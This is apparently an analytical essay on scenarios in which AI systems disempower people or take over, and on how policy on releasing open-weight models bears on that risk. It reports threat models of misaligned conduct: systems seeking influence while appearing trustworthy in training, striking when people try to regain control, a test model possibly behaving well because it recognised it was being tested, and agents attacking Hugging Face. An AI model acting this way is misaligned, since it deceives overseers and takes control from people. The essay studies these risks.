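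Some systems may also seek influence for its own sake. Training favours good performance, which is also a good way to gain influence, so training can't easily separate these systems from helpful ones. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Developers could use AI to watch for influence-seeking, but the same problem could arise in training the monitors.

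As long as institutions work, influence-seeking systems gain most by being useful. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could cause some automated systems to fail, which would worsen the crisis and expose others to conditions unlike those in their training. Once people could no longer recover from a general failure, systems that had behaved well to keep their position would gain more by seizing what they could. Military leaders might find that their orders are not carried out.

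In the discussion under the essay, Christiano said that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted the scenario for another reason, arguing that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a collapse and so should police each other. He said that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this was unlikely without strong coordination. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that China's military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. He added that AI systems might strike if they expected people to take back the influence they had lost.

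Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. This favours diffusion if it limits each system's power. But his reply is about avoiding a catastrophe, which is a weaker goal than keeping people in control. Systems that police each other to protect their own influence may keep order very well, and people might still be unable to take that influence back. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared delegating to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. He argued that people eventually can't reverse the decision, because almost everyone active in the world, including the AI systems, opposes reversing it.

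### Competition without a culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks competition could remove people from control without any one system or company being mainly responsible. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several versions of a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade faster with each other than with anyone else. Within a few years, they have replaced most of their workers, on generous retirement terms, and can supply each other with everything they need.

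People get cheap goods, so they can't easily persuade a court that the companies are harming them. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people agree that the companies threaten human survival, stopping them would mean a civil war. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines do not.

In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first, but the ending is the same. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He calls such a process *agent-agnostic* because it continues no matter who carries out each step. Aligning or shutting down one company's system might therefore change little.

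Boards could stop listening to their AI systems for competitive reasons, even if those systems serve shareholders. This is a reply to the objection that these companies seem to be misaligned in the ordinary way, because shareholders need food and water and a system that served them would warn the board before either ran out. Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million a year if both boards review their systems' decisions. If only one board stops, its company earns $12 million and the other earns $5 million. If both stop, each earns $7 million. Each board does better by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop and both companies end up poorer. Neither board then knows what its system is doing, even though both systems followed instructions.

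How far this goes depends on how much staying responsive to people slows a company's growth. If it reduces an automated company's growth from 30% a year to 29%, a rival that starts at the same size and ignores people will be only about 8% larger after ten years. If it reduces growth to 20%, the rival will be more than twice as large. A government could require every company to stay responsive, but in Critch's story governments are competing too.

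### What political checks need from people

Zuckerberg models his balance of power on democratic institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such institutions serve people partly because they can't run without human participation. People also influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. The table applies their argument to five checks on power.

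| Check on power | What it needs from people now | What could make people less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and taxation | Taxes, work and voluntary compliance | A state that lives on taxes from AI profits |
| Army and police | People willing to carry out orders | Automated forces that never refuse |
| Courts | Officials who use their judgement, and laws that people can follow | AI that drafts and interprets laws too complex for people |
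| Markets | Workers who earn wages and spend them | AI that does the same work for less |
| Protest and revolt | Crowds that the state can't easily stop | AI surveillance that predicts unrest |

Whether political history supports Zuckerberg depends on why these checks worked. One explanation is that the powerful competed with each other. A commenter on *Prefer law to values* (2009), a post by the economist Robin Hanson, wrote that people tamed elites, who had cheated for 6,000 years, by making them compete, and that plentiful, competing AIs might be tamed the same way. Kulveit and colleagues instead emphasise that states depended on their people. States extended political rights and paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

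Both explanations are probably partly right, but only rivalry carries over easily to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments have less need to tax citizens and can be less responsive to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while the state depends on its citizens may therefore last after some of that dependence is gone. But Norway still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

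Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence each other in ways that harm people as well as in ways that protect them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and culture. Protecting people in one area can also leave them more exposed in another. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI, people have an income, but they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers and the government gains leverage over them. All of this can happen without any AI system scheming, while each one does what its user asks.

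Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have historically fought over new technologies and changed how they spread. There are already signs of opposition. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government for a framework to slow development.

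Jedlička seems right that a smooth decline is only one possibility. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because somebody needs the people who take part, so resistance is likely to be more effective early than late. People may not feel much urgency while resistance would still work. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Conflict is also dangerous, and Jedlička expects that some of the worst disruption could come from people's reactions to the mere prospect of advanced AI.

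Zuckerberg gives an economic reason to expect people to remain necessary. Computing power will always be limited, so it may make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs. This could preserve many jobs, but not necessarily good pay. An employer won't pay a clerk more than the cost of running an AI that does the same work. That cost falls as AI becomes more efficient, unless computing power becomes more expensive at the same rate.

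### Living under the law of stronger neighbours

Hanson doubts that people must be necessary to AI systems, or share their values, to live well among them. He compares living in a world of far more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't study surveys of the locals' values, but cares about knowing some people there, affordable goods and protection from theft. He argues that people could live comfortably off their property in a very rich world if machines use the same law to keep peace with people as they use among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that paying younger generations under enforceable contracts to preserve particular loyalties would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AI systems will always have benign values.

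The argument holds only if AI systems have a use for law among themselves and would lose by making an exception for human property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* considers when powerful creatures would gain by taking what people own. At first glance, they would gain if the property was worth more to them, after the cost of seizing it, than whatever its human owner could produce with it. Suppose some land is worth $100 to an AI, seizing it costs $10, and its owner could use it to produce goods worth $20. The AI would gain $90 by seizing the land, but at most $20 by trading with the owner. Law protects the owner if it raises the cost of seizure above $80, for example because other AI systems fear that their own property will be next.

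That fear is more plausible if the systems differ greatly in strength, since the weaker ones would have reason to defend the rule. As Alexander noted about human rights, it gives people no protection if excluding them sets no precedent. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* makes the related point that property is only a social convention. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that even successful trade would be a poor substitute for shared values, because a world economy aimed at pleasing people would give them far more than one that only traded with them.

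Hanson's case supports the claim that people could be safe better than it supports the sixth premise. He expects people to have a comfortable, "if not central", place in this future. Kulveit and colleagues cite a parallel from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of their descendants lived well, which may be a good outcome.

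### What a billion users would prove

Adoption of personal agents requires only that people trust them, and people may trust agents that don't deserve it. Mass adoption therefore wouldn't prove that the agents are aligned with their users, though Zuckerberg would take it as proof.

How strongly an agent's popularity suggests that it is sound depends on whether users would notice a fault. Suppose a new agent has an 80% chance of being sound, and a sound agent has a 90% chance of becoming popular. If a faulty agent behaves perfectly until it has much more power, it is just as likely to become popular, so popularity leaves the chance that the agent is sound at 80%. If users notice enough faults to halve a faulty agent's chance of becoming popular, popularity raises the chance that the agent is sound to about 89%. Popularity is the weakest evidence against Christiano's influence-seeking systems,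 because they gain power by becoming popular.

People also keep using products they have doubts about. Platformer notes that Zuckerberg described his social networks in similarly hopeful terms, and that New Mexico has since declared his company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become harder to refuse as more of social and cultural life takes place through it, so continued use would become weaker evidence of trust.

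Zuckerberg also proposes a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see what a person's agent is doing, which would make scrutiny harder. There are good reasons for this, including protection from governments. But a billion people who each see only one agent might not notice a pattern that someone comparing a thousand agents would find. They could share complaints, though only about behaviour they recognised as wrong.

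### Obedient systems in rival hands

The alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that disaster could follow even if Zuckerberg is right and every agent does what its owner wants. Herd expects the first AI systems with general human-level ability to follow orders, because that is probably easier to build than good values and because the people in charge like power. Those people could try a *pivotal act*, which here means using their system to stop anyone else from building one. Herd expects them not to, because early systems would be too weak to do it cleanly, the attempt could start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might lose their nerve.

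Systems that can improve themselves would then spread to more and more owners, until one owner told its system to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, which gives every owner a reason to attack early. He thinks a handful of governments could coexist for a while, as the nine nuclear powers do now, but not indefinitely. As in the one-is-enough case, a single system could be enough, though here a person gives the order. If each owner independently had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred.

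One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins outright, a pivotal act can't be so difficult. But if a pivotal act is too difficult, even a successful attacker can't stop someone else from building a rival system later. Herd replied that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody, and that the worst person might be the one to attempt it. An owner could also attack in the mistaken belief that they would win, and a failed attack could kill a great many people.

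Other commenters thought that AI advisers would foresee the disaster and propose a way to cooperate, or that more owners would strengthen deterrence because everyone else would unite against an attacker. Deterrence requires the others to know who attacked and to be able to hit back, which is doubtful if the attacker has prepared in secret. Another objection was that few fields besides biotechnology favour attack as strongly as Herd assumes. His argument probably depends most on that assumption, because many obedient systems could coexist if defence is strong, much as armed states do, whereas each new owner adds to the danger if attack is strong, even though every system is aligned.

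After the discussion, Herd wrote that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. He hopes that the first people to command a superhuman system will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the moratorium. They would then use their system to work out how to give an AI good values, and launch a superintelligence that acts on those values without taking orders. That plan would stop the spread of such systems and so end the balance that was supposed to protect everyone. If it worked, people would no longer be in control, and their safety would depend on the good values of the AI in charge.

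## What the two views imply for releasing models

Herd's moratorium would leave one project in charge of the most advanced AI, while the strongest supporters of open weights would let developers publish almost anything. At least three options fall between these. A developer can publish weights after testing the model, or give defenders a head start and then publish. Or several developers can compete at the frontier and all keep their weights closed.

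The table compares these choices by the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The baseline is a single closed project that tests its model. The other rows assume that several developers train their own models, each as likely to be misaligned as the single project's.

| Choice | Independent failures, majority needed | Shared failures, majority needed | One failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights freely | Lower risk | Higher | Much higher |
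| Publish after testing | Lower | Somewhat higher | Higher |
| Give defenders a head start, then publish | Lower | Somewhat higher | Higher, but less so where defences can be ready in time |
| Keep several closed developers | Lower | About the same | Higher |
| Concentrate the frontier in one project | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |

### Why the effects change direction

Having several closed developers reduces the risk if their models fail independently and a disaster would require most of them to fail, because the sound models would probably outweigh the faulty ones. If all the models have the same fault, several developers are as risky as one. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, each additional developer adds to the risk.

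In the nine-system example, each model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. In the majority case, a single project would have to cut that chance to about 2% to be as safe as nine independent developers. In the one-is-enough case, each of the nine developers would have to cut it to about 2.5% to be as safe, together, as a single project at 20%.

Publishing a model's weights raises the risk even when failures are shared. If closed developers discover that they have all made the same mistake, each can shut down its model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public. Losing that option matters less when failures are independent, because sound systems still hold most of the resources, and open weights give some of those systems to defenders whom a hosted service would refuse.

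Publishing could also reduce the number of independent models, since a company that can adapt a free model has less reason to train its own. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In August, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If most applications end up running on two or three model families, much of the benefit in the first column disappears.

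Testing lowers the risk without changing which choice is safest. If tests catch three-quarters of misaligned models and developers scrap them, each developer's chance of putting a misaligned model into use falls from 20% to 5%. In the one-is-enough case, the risk from nine independent developers falls from 87% to 37%, but a single project using the same tests has a risk of 5%. If every developer uses the same test, their models are also more likely to share the faults it misses.

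Giving defenders a head start can increase the number of failures needed for a catastrophe, because defenders fix some vulnerabilities before a rogue system can use them. This works better for software than for biology, and it doesn't make any model less likely to be misaligned.

The table leaves out Zuckerberg's main worry about a single project, that the people running it could abuse their power. The United States and China would also have to agree on who runs the project, and governments would have to stop everyone else from training a rival, so one developer can't choose this option alone.

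### A release decision worked through

Suppose a company has a new model that is better at long network attacks than any open-weight model, but slightly worse than the best closed one. In a few test runs, the model went beyond its instructions. It behaved well in the others, but the testers can't tell whether that was because it recognised that it was being tested. The company has to decide whether to publish the weights.

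A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should compare the model with what attackers can already download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. If that estimate holds, somebody else will probably publish a comparable model in about five months, so the release would give attackers access roughly five months earlier.

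Whether those months do more harm than good depends on how ready defenders are. Suppose criminals using the public model cause an extra $300 million of damage a month for the three months organisations take to repair the flaws it can find, and an extra $50 million a month after that. Suppose also that defenders who download it prevent $100 million of damage a month.

- Publishing today loses $200 million a month for three months and gains $50 million a month for two, a net loss of $500 million.
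- Giving defenders three months' early access and then publishing avoids the bad months and gains $100 million.
- Never publishing gains and loses nothing.

On these invented figures, publishing after a three-month head start is the best option. But if the repairs take eight months instead of three, that option loses $400 million, and the company would do better not to publish.

The calculation changes if the model's alignment is uncertain, because publishing it could spread a hidden fault specific to that model. A rival's release in five months would give criminals similar hacking skills anyway, but it would not spread that fault. If publishing has even a 0.1% chance of leading to a population of rogue AIs that does $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, which cancels the gain from the head start. Tests can't rule out a chance that small. Even 300 test runs without an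 incident are consistent with a true rate of about 1% per run, and the model may behave differently outside tests.

Because the company can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public, it has good reason to keep them private for now, offer a monitored hosted version, and give defenders a version with fewer refusals. If an equally capable open model appears in the meantime, most of the hacking argument for waiting disappears, but the alignment argument remains.

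Waiting leaves defenders outside the early-access programme without the model, and without a separately trained alternative to existing open models. If the company distilled its model from one that is already public, defenders lose less by waiting, and publishing the model is also less likely to introduce a new fault.

### What the companies want

Amodei says in Anthropic's July statement that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has. Misuse and misalignment come second. He asks for three measures:

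- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The first two measures would slow Chinese laboratories, which train many of the strongest models outside the United States. In the majority case, slowing them could weaken a useful check on American systems, but if one failure is enough, it removes some chances of disaster. Restricting distillation might also make the remaining models more independent. Mandatory testing addresses misalignment more directly. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since they would endanger China too.

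The July letter's signatories oppose premature restrictions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the letter to the shock of Kimi K3's release. Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and that distillation needs targeted rules. But he doubts that broad access favours defenders, and he disputes the signatories' claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

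Critics, including Sacks, accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. The reported lobbying doesn't directly contradict Amodei, because a restriction need not be a ban. The signatories also have commercial interests, so motives are a poor guide to who is right.

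Meta's proposal to share unfinished models with the government would allow some testing before training ends, which suits Zuckerberg's opposition to delay. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes his warning that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. He also says that Meta's independent board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. However, an unfinished model can gain abilities or change its behaviour later in training, so the final version needs testing too.

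The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise. American laboratories would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each passes an independent risk evaluation. The paper admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model.

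### Waiting for a first small disaster

Alexander would not try to ban open weights now, since he expects a ban to follow the first serious harm from criminals anyway. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he argues that safety advocates who demanded a ban before then would use up their political influence and probably fail. He would save that influence for dangers that might give no warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

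The case for waiting is fairly persuasive for hacking, where many small attacks are likely to come before a very large one, but it is harder to make for biology. Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one and prompt a ban. But he acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points.

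The chance of a warning attack depends on how quickly effectiveness doubles. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each takes four months, the period lasts three years. If attacks happen at random and average one every two years, the chance of no attack in that time is about 22%. If each doubling takes one month, the period lasts nine months and the chance of no attack rises to about 69%. Alexander thinks AI would make attacks more frequent. At an average of two a year, the chance of no attack in nine months falls back to about 22%, which is still high for a danger on this scale.

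A ban on releasing open weights would stop only later releases, so the warning has to come before anyone publishes a model capable of irreversible harm. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may discover only after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Political events since July partly support Alexander. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives had a bill ready two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. But a bill introduced quickly may still take a long time to pass, and the attack came from a closed laboratory. The attacks with DeepSeek's open model that CrowdStrike reported in October are a closer test. A month later, the congressional report that Uren describes recommended building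 up American open models, along with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. These attacks have not yet led to the general ban that Alexander predicts, though he might say that the damage has been too small.

He may also be too pessimistic about warnings from misaligned AI. A superintelligent system might hide until it could win, but less capable systems may keep revealing themselves before a more capable one learns to hide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, left thousands of messages behind. Counting on such warnings would be risky, because developers will try to train away visible misbehaviour and may leave only the hidden kind.

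### Diversity without open release

Governments could fund separately trained models without publishing their weights. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed an international network of non-profit laboratories that would research defences against rogue AI. A network is less vulnerable than a single project to one laboratory's mistake or to capture by one government. If the laboratories don't publish the weights, they can also withdraw a faulty model.

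In the majority case, the network could provide much of the benefit of diffusion without the permanence of open release. But laboratories that exchange researchers, data and methods may all make the same mistakes, so the network's funders would have to pay for real differences in training. If one failure is enough, each laboratory also adds another chance of an accident or theft. The network would help small defenders only if it gave them access to its models, perhaps through a hosted service that could distinguish legitimate users, such as hospitals, from hackers.

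### The rules in December 2026

Publishing a model's weights in the United States appears to require no federal permission. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review. But The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials told companies on 4 August that the tests would not cover open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw these models if testers find a fault after release. In July, according to the *New York Times* report, the White House preferred bans on specific Chinese models to a blanket ban.

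Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models. In September it advanced a bill to encourage their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which may require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI that helps build its successors. The Commerce Department has also moved towards Anthropic's position on chips, issuing an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

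The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules that cover open weights. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence can exempt a general-purpose model from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not if the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These obligations began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

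Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just started. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Open weights make part of its job easier, since officials can test a model without the developer's help. The Commission's research centre is already running Chinese open-weight models on its own computers without negotiating special access, LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports.

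On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The restrictions were still a proposal in late November, but companies must already register certain transfers of these technologies abroad, such as sales and licences, before making them. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes the scope of both the list and the registration duty as unsettled.

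The draft would require an export licence for a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists these as 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or usage. In October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, were over the size threshold.

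However, the draft is less strict on open weights than these thresholds suggest. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry as saying that publishing AI technology openly would qualify for nearly automatic licences. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, as would letting foreigners use a hosted model. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). It is unclear how the proposed ban on exporting AI attack tools would apply to a general model with similar capabilities.

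Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. Until the export list is final, the exemption for public technology may discourage caution. ChinaTalk points out that it gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.
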